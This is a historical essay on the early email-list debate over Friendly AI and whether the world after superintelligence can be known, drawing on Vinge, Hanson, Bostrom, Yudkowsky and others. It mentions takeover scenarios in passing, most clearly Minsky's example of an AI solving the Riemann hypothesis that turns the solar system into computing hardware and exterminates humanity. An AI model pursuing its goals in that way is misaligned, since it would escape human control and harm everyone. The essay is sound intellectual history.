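# Can the Singularity Be Planned For? The Early Debate over Friendly AI

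## What was the debate about, and who took part?

The debate over Friendly AI was about whether people can know enough about what would follow the creation of minds more intelligent than their own to prepare for it. It began in the late 1990s among programmers, scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers, many of whom knew one another from email lists, and it continued on those lists into the mid-2000s. The people at the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit, argued that careful designers could build an AI that would make the outcome good. Some critics replied that nobody knew enough to be so confident. Others thought that the uncertainty called for different measures, such as public control.

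### Good and Vinge

The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the basic idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Good reasoned that designing machines is one of those tasks, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the later debate is about that condition.

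Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, had been speaking about a coming "singularity" since the 1980s. Vinge (1993) set out the idea in *The Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways this could happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, people might become so closely linked to their machines that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Whichever came first, the new minds would drive technical progress, including the creation of even better minds, and people would have to discard their old models of the future. How much of the future this would make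 unknowable became a separate dispute. Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the event, though he thought people might influence how it began.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the author of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, used the word more loosely to mean technological change so fast that it makes "a rupture in the fabric of human history". That definition appears in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a Foresight Institute page of news items from 2000 and 2001. The debate over Friendly AI was mostly about the Singularity in Vinge's narrower sense.

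### The Extropians list and the 1998 symposium

People who took Vinge seriously tended to meet on the Extropians list, an email list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. One of the most active was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American programmer. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the "continuous sheen of futurism" on the Extropians list and its members' taste for spectacular technology and impressive reasoning.

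Robin Hanson, an economist who was then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he organized a symposium on Vinge's version of it. According to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he drew up a list of 34 people, including himself, and invited them to write comments. Thirteen did, and Vinge responded to them. Then, from 6 to 20 September 1998, Vinge, the commentators and anyone else who wanted to join discussed the concept on the Extropians list. Hanson's list of invitees included the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Good, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later worked at Oxford. It also included Yudkowsky, who turned nineteen during the discussion, going by the birth date in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research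 Institute*.

Hanson had wanted a focused discussion but did not get one. His site keeps some of the messages in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). On 7 September Hanson was asking what exactly Vinge claimed about the speed of change. In an answer that Hanson posted on the 16th, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of further technical progress, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than past advances. Vinge said he liked to speculate about the rest, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Thirty-three minutes later Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" and gave up. He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to focus a discussion, and now concluded that it amounted to little more than big changes once superhumans arrive. Other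 members had meanwhile turned to their own versions, which involved nanotechnology, uploading (copying a human mind into a computer), or AI that improves itself.

### From email lists to an institute

Some members wanted to act on the Singularity as well as discuss it. In September 1998 an Extropian post, *Singularity mailing list*, advertised a side list on practical ways to "prepare for/survive" the event. Yudkowsky went further in the spring of 1999 and announced a restricted list for "Singularitarians", people who hoped to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". According to the announcement, *LIST*, members were to discuss specific efforts there and debate the Singularity itself elsewhere. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, told the Extropians that he planned to spark a new AI industry through open-source AI development. The industry would then lead to the Singularity,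 with a target date of 2010.

SL4 followed within weeks, with its first message on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked futurist ideas by how startling they are. It became the specialists' list, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with moderators and a preference for advanced topics. But its chat room ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute's, and SL4's organisers noted on their page a "considerable overlap" between the people in the two.

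Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that summer with Brian and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs. The organisation, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, lists the same three founders and the same year in its own history. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), the document behind the New Year's announcement, includes a note that dates the founding to July, and Timelines gives the date as 27 July.

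The founders' aims are less clear. MIRI's staff now write that the aim was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised only between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with humane values would be a problem. Yet the purpose on the Institute's early tax forms, as Timelines reproduces it, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two accounts can both be true, since someone can want a friendly machine for years before seeing how hard it would be to build one. The Institute also still wanted to hurry after Yudkowsky had recognised the problem. Text that a blogger copied from its website in April 2004, in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), still described a non-profit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

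### The terms

People at the Institute gave the debate much of its vocabulary. Most of these terms are in the glossary of a nearly book-length document that Yudkowsky released in June 2001.

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) kept Vinge's 1993 distinction between "weak" and "strong" superintelligence. A weak superintelligence thinks like a human but enormously faster, while a strong one differs from a human roughly as a human differs from a chimpanzee or a dog. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would arrive at a single human insight, even after a thousand years of "doggy living."

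Seed AI is AI built to improve its own design, so that it can start below human level and surpass it. The closest thing to an example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It consisted mostly of rules of thumb that could change other rules of thumb, including the ones that made the changes. One rule changed "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". Yudkowsky regarded Eurisko as, in a sense, the first attempt at a seed AI, although it had no general intelligence.

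People who expected a seed AI to succeed disagreed about how fast it would improve. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to superhuman within hours, days or months. (Yudkowsky's glossary entry allows only hours or days.) Vinge had imagined this surprising even the researchers, who would protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters". In a soft takeoff, the same rise takes years or decades. Vinge's example, in the posts by Finney and colleagues, was "Metaman", the idea that people and their machines are slowly growing into a single global organism. He listed hard takeoff, soft takeoff and no Singularity at all as the cases to plan for. When he let himself bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff as most likely, followed by no Singularity. The speed matters a great deal for anyone who wants to prepare, because people can notice and correct problems during a soft takeoff but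 have only their earlier preparations to rely on in a hard one.

Friendly AI, with a capital F, is AI designed to be and remain beneficial to humans, even as it changes itself. Yudkowsky used the word to describe the AI's behaviour, not to suggest that it would feel friendship. A standard example of the opposite, which he had heard from Minsky, is an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. In Yudkowsky's terms, this AI has the wrong supergoal, a goal that an AI pursues for its own sake and from which its other goals derive. If its supergoal were Friendliness, it would pursue the proof only as far as doing so served Friendliness. The hard part was giving an AI such a supergoal when its designers could not fully say what it should contain.

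### Who stood where

The camps in this debate overlapped. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and then the chief technology officer of a company called Webmind, praised *Creating Friendly AI* in a quote at the front of the work as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". He later disputed much of what the Institute's people believed, and in 2007 he became its director of research. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a repost of a Wikipedia article, Bostrom, who came to specialize in risks that could end humanity, was on the Institute's advisory board by 2011, and Kurzweil was one of its directors. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was less close to the Institute. He wanted governments to regulate AI and did not think private designers should settle the matter among themselves. Hanson also remained outside the Institute, and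 he and Yudkowsky were still arguing about the speed of takeoff on a blog at the end of 2008.

The Institute moved from Georgia to California in February 2005. The first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, provided a public venue for a debate that had taken place almost entirely on email lists. According to the SL4 post *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, the summit's founders were Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director.

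### Reading the emails

Most of what survives from before 2006 is email, and people wrote it quickly. In his message of 16 September 1998, Vinge approvingly repeated another member's apology for writing a post in one pass, because otherwise it "would have never seen the light of day". They also joked often. Mitchell Porter, another member, announced that he had settled all the open questions by flipping a coin. Yudkowsky retold the symposium as a chapter of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity reveals itself to each expert in the terms of his own field. To Vinge, the mathematician, it is something unknowable, and to Hanson, the economist, it is one more revolution at a "rapid but knowable pace".

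A flat assertion in a post may be a settled view, a tease, or a reply to something sent the week before, and the writers rarely said which. Yudkowsky closed his messages with a standing disclaimer: "I'm not telling you everything I think I know." Dates matter too, because he changed his mind about important things between 1999 and 2003, and critics sometimes answered a view he had already dropped. The surviving selection isn't neutral either. Of the fifteen posts on Hanson's site, four are by Hanson, who was both a party to the argument and its editor. The longer documents are a better guide to what people were prepared to defend, but even these were revised quickly. *Creating Friendly AI* went through four numbered versions between 7 and 15 June 2001.

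### Three disputes in one

Three different disagreements run through these messages, often within a single post.

One question was whether anyone could predict what the world would be like once superintelligence existed. Hanson thought economics could still help predict it, while Vinge thought most of our models would fail.

Another question is about control, that is, whether designers can build a mind so that it turns out well. The answer about prediction doesn't settle this. Astronomers can predict an eclipse but have no way to change it. Someone with a thermostat can be fairly sure of the temperature in the living room next month without knowing what the weather will be. A person could therefore agree with Vinge that the future can't be predicted and still hope to build a Friendly AI, or reject his view and think the project hopeless.

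The last question is whether the Institute's people were justified in speaking so confidently. Even if control was possible in principle, the group might have been wrong to think it knew how to achieve it. It might also have been right by luck, with arguments too weak to justify its claims.

In a post of 18 September 1998, one of those by Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky based his forecast of the Singularity on confidence in his own ability. He wrote that with computing power equal to a human brain's and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could probably have a superhuman intelligence running within five years. He then asked himself why he believed the Singularity would happen at all, and answered, "Because I, personally, think I can do it." A reader who doubts his ability may therefore feel entitled to reject the forecast. Critics also confused questions about Yudkowsky with questions about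 AI when they took his manner as evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

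## What did it mean to call the Singularity unknowable?

Vinge used two images to describe what people could not know about the Singularity. The first, in his 1993 essay, was "an opaque wall across the future", which he said science-fiction writers had come to feel when they tried to work out in detail what technology would do. They had once been free to place godlike minds millions of years ahead, but when they extrapolated carefully they now found such minds only decades away, and they couldn't see how to continue the story from there.

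The other picture was a comparison Vinge liked to make between Mark Twain and a goldfish. If you brought Twain to the present in a time machine, he said, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and he would probably have a very good time, but you could not explain it to a goldfish at all. Earlier inventions had consequences that nobody expected, but people could understand them once they arrived, as Twain could. Vinge thought that after the creation of superhuman intelligence, people would be as unable to understand what followed as the goldfish.

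Vinge's boldest wording comes from a *Wired* interview, *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995). Kelly asked him what a singularity meant for a culture, and Vinge answered that he used the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

That is strong unknowability, the claim that people can know nothing useful beforehand about the world after the Singularity. Weak unknowability is the claim that this world will be much harder to understand beforehand than past changes were, though people may still predict some of it. The strong claim is far easier to refute than the weak one, because a single sound and useful prediction would disprove it. A few commenters in Hanson's 1998 symposium, including Bostrom and Nielsen, looked for such a prediction.

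Vinge argued by analogy in 1993. Animals adapt to problems mostly at the pace of natural selection, he wrote, while humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same kind of simulation faster still would open a period as different from the human past "as we humans are from the lower animals". But this argument is about speed, and speed doesn't explain why a goldfish can't understand a human, since it wouldn't understand one who thought at a thousandth of the usual pace either. Vinge needed a further premise, that no mind can understand one far above it. The goldfish is one example of that premise and gives no reason to think it holds at every level of intelligence.

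### What the word covered

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, had found three meanings of "Singularity" in use, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick repeated in his comment for the symposium. In the *transcension*, people become more than human, by augmentation or uploading, and turn into something completely different and unknowable. The *inflexion point* is when the S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and starts to level off. The *prediction horizon*, which Sandberg also called the wall, is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what happens because it is too weird.

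A historian could mark the inflexion point on a graph afterwards, and it has nothing to do with knowledge. The transcension and the prediction horizon are easier to confuse, since both involve not knowing. Broderick called the resemblance "just a side-effect of our ignorance". A horizon depends on where the observer stands, and it isn't evidence that something godlike lies beyond it. Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous of the three ideas. Discussions of it tended to end with someone saying that nobody could predict anything about the world afterwards, much as believers end an argument by appealing to the will of God.

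Vinge's own meaning was close to the horizon. In his replies to the commentators, he said that the wall was part of what he had wanted to convey. He had taken the word "singularity" from general relativity, and ultimately from mathematics, where he understood it as a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. Max More, a philosopher who had also written for the symposium, quotes another passage in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* in which Vinge denied that "some variable blows up to infinity". This borrowed meaning is much milder than "completely unknowable", because a physicist whose model fails at a singularity concludes that she needs a better model.

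Bostrom divided the concept into three claims: that progress will become extremely fast (Verticality), that superhuman minds will exist (Superintelligence), and that the world afterwards is unknowable and not just poorly known (Unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether all three belonged to the definition. If superhuman minds arrived and progress became extremely fast, but people had foreseen the results quite well, it was unclear whether there had been no Singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question but wanted it settled so that people would stop talking past one another. He would have preferred to leave Unpredictability out of the definition, because it tended to create "a mental block" and because, if it were true, nobody would have a reason to try to shape the outcome.

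### What Bostrom thought people could predict

Bostrom doubted Unpredictability even assuming the other two claims were true. He predicted that a superintelligence would start to colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he thought economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. And since people would build the first superintelligences, or become them, they should be able to influence what those minds valued. Minds with very advanced technology could make the world fit their values, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly where the world was going.

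Bostrom called this last idea the track hypothesis. Each value that the first superintelligence might plausibly have defines a track, and a world that gets onto a track follows it to the end, where matter is arranged to contain as much of that value as possible. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one.

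Bostrom acknowledged that such knowledge has limits. If the dominant value were pleasure, people might still fail to work out which physical structures produce the most of it, and even if they succeeded, they wouldn't know how the experiences in such a universe would feel. He granted that, in that respect, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But people can predict the behaviour of creatures whose experience they can't imagine. For example, a zoologist can predict when bats will leave the roost without knowing what it is like to be a bat.

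The colonisation wave is the boldest of these forecasts. It is plausible because more matter and energy would help with almost any goal, but a superintelligence with modest or private aims would be an exception. Bostrom noted that the forecast put him at odds with Vinge, who had suggested to Kelly that we meet no aliens because advanced civilisations are too weird for us to interact with. A sphere of colonised stars would be hard to miss, however weird the colonists were. (Mitchell Porter's coin, in the posts by Finney and colleagues, came down against the wave.)

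The economic forecast assumes several competing agents, but Bostrom himself suspected that there might be only one. Yudkowsky's comment for the symposium raised the same difficulty in a much more extreme form. He wrote that people's expectations about the future ultimately rest on evolution, everyday-scale physics and game theory among mortals, none of which would survive. He asked whether superintelligences would have conflicting goals or limited resources, and whether there would even be more than one of them. His answer to the question of what life would be like after the Singularity was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Yet in the same comment he made a fairly specific forecast, writing of the last sunrise before something reshapes the Earth and the Sun into computing elements.

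The track hypothesis is more useful than either of the other forecasts, and more conditional. It reduces many unknowns to one, the values of the first superintelligence. Bostrom assumed that these would be its creators' values unless someone made a serious mistake. People at the Singularity Institute went on to spend years working on the possibility of such a mistake.

### Goldfish, insects and universal machines

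Hanson rejected Vinge's goldfish comparison, which assumes that each creature is a complete mystery to those well below it in intelligence. He thought the sciences of mind instead supported a sharp line between minds that can handle abstract ideas and minds that can't. Theories of language, logic and computation all contain a similar line between systems that can express a wide range of claims and compute a huge range of results and systems that are vastly more restricted. On this view, goldfish fail to understand us because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly. Humans are on the other side of the line, along with whatever comes after them. Whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another should then depend mostly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds.

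Hanson also pointed out that humanity as a whole can understand more than any individual can. Groups already manage systems too complex for any one person. He allowed that the best account of the new minds might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop them or follow an explanation of them. People had, for example, learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. He rejected Vinge's image of a wall and wrote that "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

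Damien Sullivan, who posted from a Caltech address, made a similar point in terms of computer science. He had written it earlier for the Extropians list, in response to Yudkowsky's talk of "Powers", minds so far above ours that they might explain why anything exists. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Many people seem able to act as one, if only by following instructions with pencil and paper. In that case, Sullivan argued, a Power would differ from a person as a Pentium differs from an 8086, an Intel chip from the 1970s. It would be faster and could hold more in memory, but there would be no problem that only it could grasp. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and Sullivan thought that people who believed in such a gap above us did so on faith. His thesis, which he called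 "very vague", was that all undamaged humans, and other sentient beings, "share the same area of comprehensibility". He added that he might never find out if he was wrong.

Both arguments seriously weaken the goldfish analogy. If there is a line between minds that can think abstractly and minds that can't, people's failure to explain the internet to a fish is no evidence about what posthumans could explain to people. But Vinge's wall was about what people can know *beforehand*, and here universality helps much less, because a universal machine needs time. Someone working through a program by hand at one step per second needs about 32 years to follow what a computer doing a billion steps per second does in one second. An Extropian post from July 1998, *Re: The Singularity*, conceded that people's detailed understanding of a superior mind might be obsolete by the time they reached it. It compared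 them to an 8086 trying to break codes that a far newer chip changed every day, but maintained that "it would still be understanding". That is true, but it doesn't help anyone make plans. Hanson's argument has the same gap, because a concept that posthumans could explain to people in 2060 was of no use to anyone in 1998.

Sullivan accepted that beings who thought a thousand times faster than people might appear and "swamp us all", though he did not consider this inevitable. He also found it implausible that even the people at the cutting edge, who keep revising their models of the world and cause much of the change themselves, would be unable to follow that change as it happened.

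Hal Finney, a programmer, asked how badly the outmatched creature really does, using insects among humans as his example. Insects probably understand nothing in the human sense, he wrote, so it means little to say that they don't understand us. But evolution has built a model of the world into their behaviour, and we can ask whether that model works about as well on humans as on everything else. To a fair extent it does. Butterflies avoid large animals, and some of the people who approach a butterfly do want to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches have done very well in human company. Finney thought people might similarly draw some simple conclusions about how posthumans will behave without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

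This is a good answer to strong unknowability. If a flea can get something useful right about humans, the size of the gap alone doesn't rule out every useful prediction. The argument is less encouraging for someone who wants to prepare. Natural selection fitted insects to life among large animals over a very long time, by killing the ones whose behaviour didn't work, whereas people would need a model of posthumans before they met any. Insects also do worst when humans do something the insects' ancestors never faced, such as putting out the first poisoned bait for cockroaches.

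### What physics and computation rule out

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, started from the line in the *Wired* interview and asked what "unknowable" could mean. He decided that Vinge meant "unpredictable", and he defined something as predictable, at least to a degree, if people have reason to think some possible futures more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would.

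On this definition, people can learn something about the future by excluding possibilities. If there are eight possible outcomes, someone who has no information gives each of them one chance in eight. If she finds out that four are impossible, she gives each of the remaining four one chance in four. She still has no idea which of those four will happen, but she can stop preparing for the ones she has ruled out.

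Nielsen wanted to derive such exclusions from physics and the theory of computation. Einstein's special theory of relativity, from 1905, implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages back in time, which is one reason to think that no AI will ever do either. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. They needed only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. So people can discover limits on every future technology by working out the consequences of theories they already have. Computer scientists have found limits too. For example, they have proved that ordinary computers cannot efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, and even modest cases would need impossible amounts of time and space.

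Vinge had once suggested, or had a character suggest, that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. But he now agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable.

These examples refute strong unknowability, unless its defenders are willing to say that the laws of physics might also fail. But the limits still allow an enormous range of futures. Nielsen admitted that the constraints he had listed were "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure whether anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions. Forecasters struggle to predict those even in existing society.

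His definition also has a weak spot, because a forecaster needs a list of outcomes before assigning them probabilities, equal or unequal. People in 1798 couldn't predict how 1898 would turn out, and people in 1898 did no better with 1998, but that was ordinary ignorance. *Re: The Singularity* said the prediction horizon that worried Vinge was "being unable to imagine possibilities at all", which would leave a forecaster without such a list.

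One can repair Nielsen's scheme by adding a ninth outcome to the eight, "something nobody has thought of". Vinge's wall then becomes the claim that the ninth outcome deserves most of the probability. Relativity can't refute that claim, because it limits the futures nobody has imagined without helping anyone to imagine them. But the claim is now a matter of degree, and two people who disagree over whether the ninth outcome should get 50 percent or 95 percent can both still plan for the other eight. This is another form of weak unknowability, and it seems the most defensible reading of Vinge's worry.

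### Vinge's answer

The commentators complained most often about "unknowable". This surprised Vinge a little, because people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. He answered with what he called a mild form of the claim. At the very least, progress and technology in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively different (and less knowable) than in the past". Elsewhere in his replies he wrote "qualitatively less understandable".

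He also kept the strong claim, as an intuition. He admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's point about abstract thought, and that several of his reasons depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like. In particular, he reasoned by analogy with distributed computer systems, in which many processes run at once and constantly start, stop and combine.

He attached an essay, written for a British science-fiction convention in 1996, in which he had tried to describe such a world. In it, a worldwide system has billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, and the boundaries between them keep changing. Very large minds form to work on extremely complex problems, then break down into "smaller souls" for tasks that involve more moving around. Vinge compared them with bacteria, which exchange genes so freely that their species hardly have borders, and with business corporations,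 whose knowledge can survive their failure. People would lose the notion of a persistent self, which Vinge called the bedrock of existence for most of us. Strange as this world would be, Vinge described it in a few paragraphs, with comparisons that most readers can follow. He seems to have noticed the irony, since he introduced the essay as a "possible flavor of unknowability" and added a "sic" and a smiley.

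Vinge's opinion had also been changing. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a more level-headed view of superhumanity, similar to Hanson's, more and more plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person but have extraordinarily good intuition, because it would draw on a vast amount of unconscious work. He thought such a creature fairly easy to imagine, since people already depend on unconscious processes for much of what they do. He also thought it worthwhile to speculate about superhumans, and said that in a soft takeoff doing so would be "a matter of life and death".

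On 7 September, in the first days of the open discussion, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that he did not literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable", and he granted that higher technologies might make radically different styles of thinking possible. He argued that most thoughtful people would accept that we can hardly envision our descendants after another billion years of improving technology. In Hanson's view, Vinge was radical because he expected a change of that size within a few years, and Hanson wanted to move on to the question of timing.

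Hanson was right that few people would dispute the weak claim, but he was too quick to conclude that Vinge had given up the strong one. Some years later, Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in an interview for the magazine *Strange Horizons* that the world after the Singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people on our side of it. In a March 2008 interview printed in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he put himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people and brought up the goldfish again. So he defended weak unknowability when critics questioned him and otherwise went back to the strong wording. I suspect the strong wording did more to make the idea famous, but he had arguments only for the weak claim.

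### Unknowable to whom?

Some people on the list objected that the Singularity would be unknowable only to someone whose intelligence stayed the same. Mike Lorrey, in the posts by Finney and colleagues, described it as the horizon of a person's vision. As people become more intelligent they see further, so the horizon recedes and nobody reaches it. Alexander Chislenko, who had commented for the symposium, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" for much the same reason, since a horizon implies an observer. He added that the point had already arrived for most people, because they had never had a working model of where civilisation was going and the future would look about equally confusing to them whatever happened.

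Vinge had heard a version of this from the roboticist Hans Moravec as early as 1982, after Vinge used the word "singularity" on a panel at an AI conference. According to the interview that Orban printed, Moravec agreed with everything except the word. "I intend to ride that curve", he said, and he expected to understand quite clearly what was going on. Vinge granted in 2008 that his claims about unintelligibility may turn out to be a "moot point" if people become smarter on the way.

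In a message of 19 September 1998, though, among the posts by Finney and colleagues, he had given a reason to keep the word. He argued that talk of a horizon suggests that the same person is still there to look at it. He gave the example of a fertilised egg that becomes a child. One might call the child just an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that the image of a traveller approaching a horizon no longer seems to fit. If people changed that much, it would be odd to say that "we" had moved along and understood the result.

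Moravec and Vinge can both be right here. Someone who grows with the technology may understand every step, while someone with an ordinary brain who has to decide today still can't see where the steps lead. A designer who wants to prepare for the Singularity has to decide today, so it would help her little if a later version of herself understood her mistakes.

In 2007 Yudkowsky tried to clear up the vocabulary in a short essay, "Three Major Singularity Schools". Kurzweil's school expects accelerating change along curves that people can extrapolate. Vinge's expects an event horizon, and Good's, to which Yudkowsky belonged, expects an intelligence explosion. Each school has a core claim and a bolder one. The event-horizon school's core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind, in a way that new gadgets alone would not. Its bolder claim is that you would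 have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do, and that the future after its creation is therefore absolutely unpredictable. People can hold all three core claims at once, but the bolder ones conflict. For example, the bolder event-horizon claim rules out extending today's curves past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. In Sandberg's terms, Yudkowsky had separated the prediction horizon from other meanings of "the Singularity", and then its modest form from its extreme one.

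Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar whom Hanson had invited to the symposium, later objected to defining the Singularity by a failure to predict. He argued that the stock market would already qualify under that definition, because nobody can reliably say what it will do next month, yet people don't think this calls for a special word.

Szabo is right that unpredictability alone can't define the Singularity, because it is far too common to distinguish one event in history. But his example differs from Vinge's case in the way the July post describes. An investor can't predict whether a share will rise, but she knows that it will rise, fall or stay where it is, and past prices give her some idea of how large a move would be unusual. Vinge claimed that people would be unable to imagine most of the possible outcomes. A defender of Vinge can therefore answer Szabo, but only by saying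 what kinds of thing people will fail to imagine.

A future that is unimaginable to one person may be roughly what another forecast. In another of the 1998 posts, Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities". He wrote that a science-fiction writer could not tell stories about such a world, while an economist might observe only a modest increase in GNP. The participants in 1998 likewise disagreed mostly about which things people could predict.

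| | People could predict | People could not predict |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | That progress would be different in kind; rough scenarios, which matter most in a soft takeoff | What superhuman minds and their world would be like; on his strong view, anything useful |
| Yudkowsky | That matter would become computing hardware and human civilisation would end | What life would be like afterwards, or whether game theory would still apply |
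| Bostrom | Colonisation of space, some competitive behaviour, and the world's general direction if they knew the dominant values | How life in that world would feel, and perhaps which physical structures would best serve the values |
| Hanson | The general nature of the new minds | The details, which fade into fog |
| Nielsen | What physics and computation rule out | Perhaps how social, political and economic institutions would develop |
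| Finney | Some simple behaviour, at a level that people can understand | The full content of posthuman thought |
| Sullivan | Anything a Power could do, in principle, if they had enough time and data | Perhaps events driven by minds a thousand times faster |

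## If the outcome cannot be known, is there any reason to try to shape it?

If strong unknowability were true, it would be hard to say why anyone should prepare for the Singularity. The argument for doing nothing goes like this:

1. Nobody can know anything useful beforehand about the world after the Singularity.
2. So nobody can know that anything people do today would make that world better.
3. So nobody has a reason to prefer one way of preparing for it to another.

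The move from 1 to 2 is sound, as long as "anything useful" includes knowledge of the form "if we do this, that will follow". The move from 2 to 3 is shakier, because people can judge some effects of a preparation before the Singularity arrives, such as whether it costs a great deal of money. The argument therefore favours doing nothing over any preparation that costs money. It equally weakens the case for hurrying, because if nobody can know anything about what follows the Singularity, someone who wants to reach it by 2005 has no better case than someone who wants to delay it for a century.

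Bostrom drew the same inference in his comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium. If Unpredictability were true, he argued, people couldn't tell where their present actions would lead after the Singularity, so trying to shape the outcome would make no sense. He counted this against Unpredictability. On its own it is weak evidence, because a claim can be both discouraging and true. But it does show that anyone who uses ignorance as a reason to do nothing has to believe that nobody can get the relevant knowledge, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody has it yet. Bostrom then gave examples of knowledge he thought people could get, and the most important one for anybody who wants to act was the track hypothesis.

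### The track hypothesis

In the symposium version, the values of the first superintelligence determine the world's future. Bostrom (1997) had already presented a longer argument in *Predictions from Philosophy?*. He last revised that essay on 19 September 1998, the day before the symposium's open discussion ended.

The longer argument starts from technology in general. As science and industry advance, people gain more power over the world and understand better what each use of that power would lead to, so they can make the world fit their desires more closely. They also learn to change the desires themselves, for example with drugs or implanted electrodes. They will choose new desires according to their higher-order desires, which are desires about what to desire, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. If many influential people share one of a few desires at the highest level, the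 world is likely to settle into one of only a few states, which Bostrom called attractors. A track is a path that leads towards an attractor and that a civilisation is unlikely to leave once it has started.

He illustrated this with a story that he admitted was somewhat ludicrous. In every civilisation like ours, one of two religions appears, A or B, with about equal probability. Its followers are so zealous and united that they come to dominate their culture. They use drugs and electrodes to keep old believers and win new ones, which works better as they grow more powerful, until they control the Earth. Then they start turning the universe into whatever they value most, perhaps giant centrifuges that spin trillions of inscriptions in praise of their god. Someone who knew all this in advance couldn't say which religion would win, but she would know that there were two possible outcomes and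 that anyone who wanted to influence which one happened had to act early.

For the real world, Bostrom's candidates included the greatest possible pleasure, the average of what present humans want to want, deep or religious experiences, reproduction, and practical goods such as safety and computing power. He added annihilation, where a track could end even if nobody wanted it.

The hypothesis allows for one track or a small number of them, and the difference matters greatly to anyone who wants to act. Bostrom discussed a convergence thesis, which holds that every civilisation ours could become would share a similar fate. If it were true, he noted, we would be powerless to change the world in the long run. Superintelligences might cause such convergence. If there is a sound reason not to colonise space indiscriminately, perhaps every superintelligence would discover it, and every civilisation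 that listened to one would stay at home. Bostrom found this less implausible than it first sounds. The distant future would then be fairly predictable, but trying to shape it would still be pointless.

He also pointed out that "we" is ambiguous in claims like these. All living humans together could easily create a society without crime, but two people can't. Similarly, a few programmers on an email list might be unable to choose a track that humanity as a whole could.

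Bostrom wrote that he didn't subscribe to any of the particular claims, and that a full argument would probably take a book. In his symposium comment, he also assumed that a superintelligence would never change its most fundamental values, so its creators would have to avoid serious mistakes when choosing those values.

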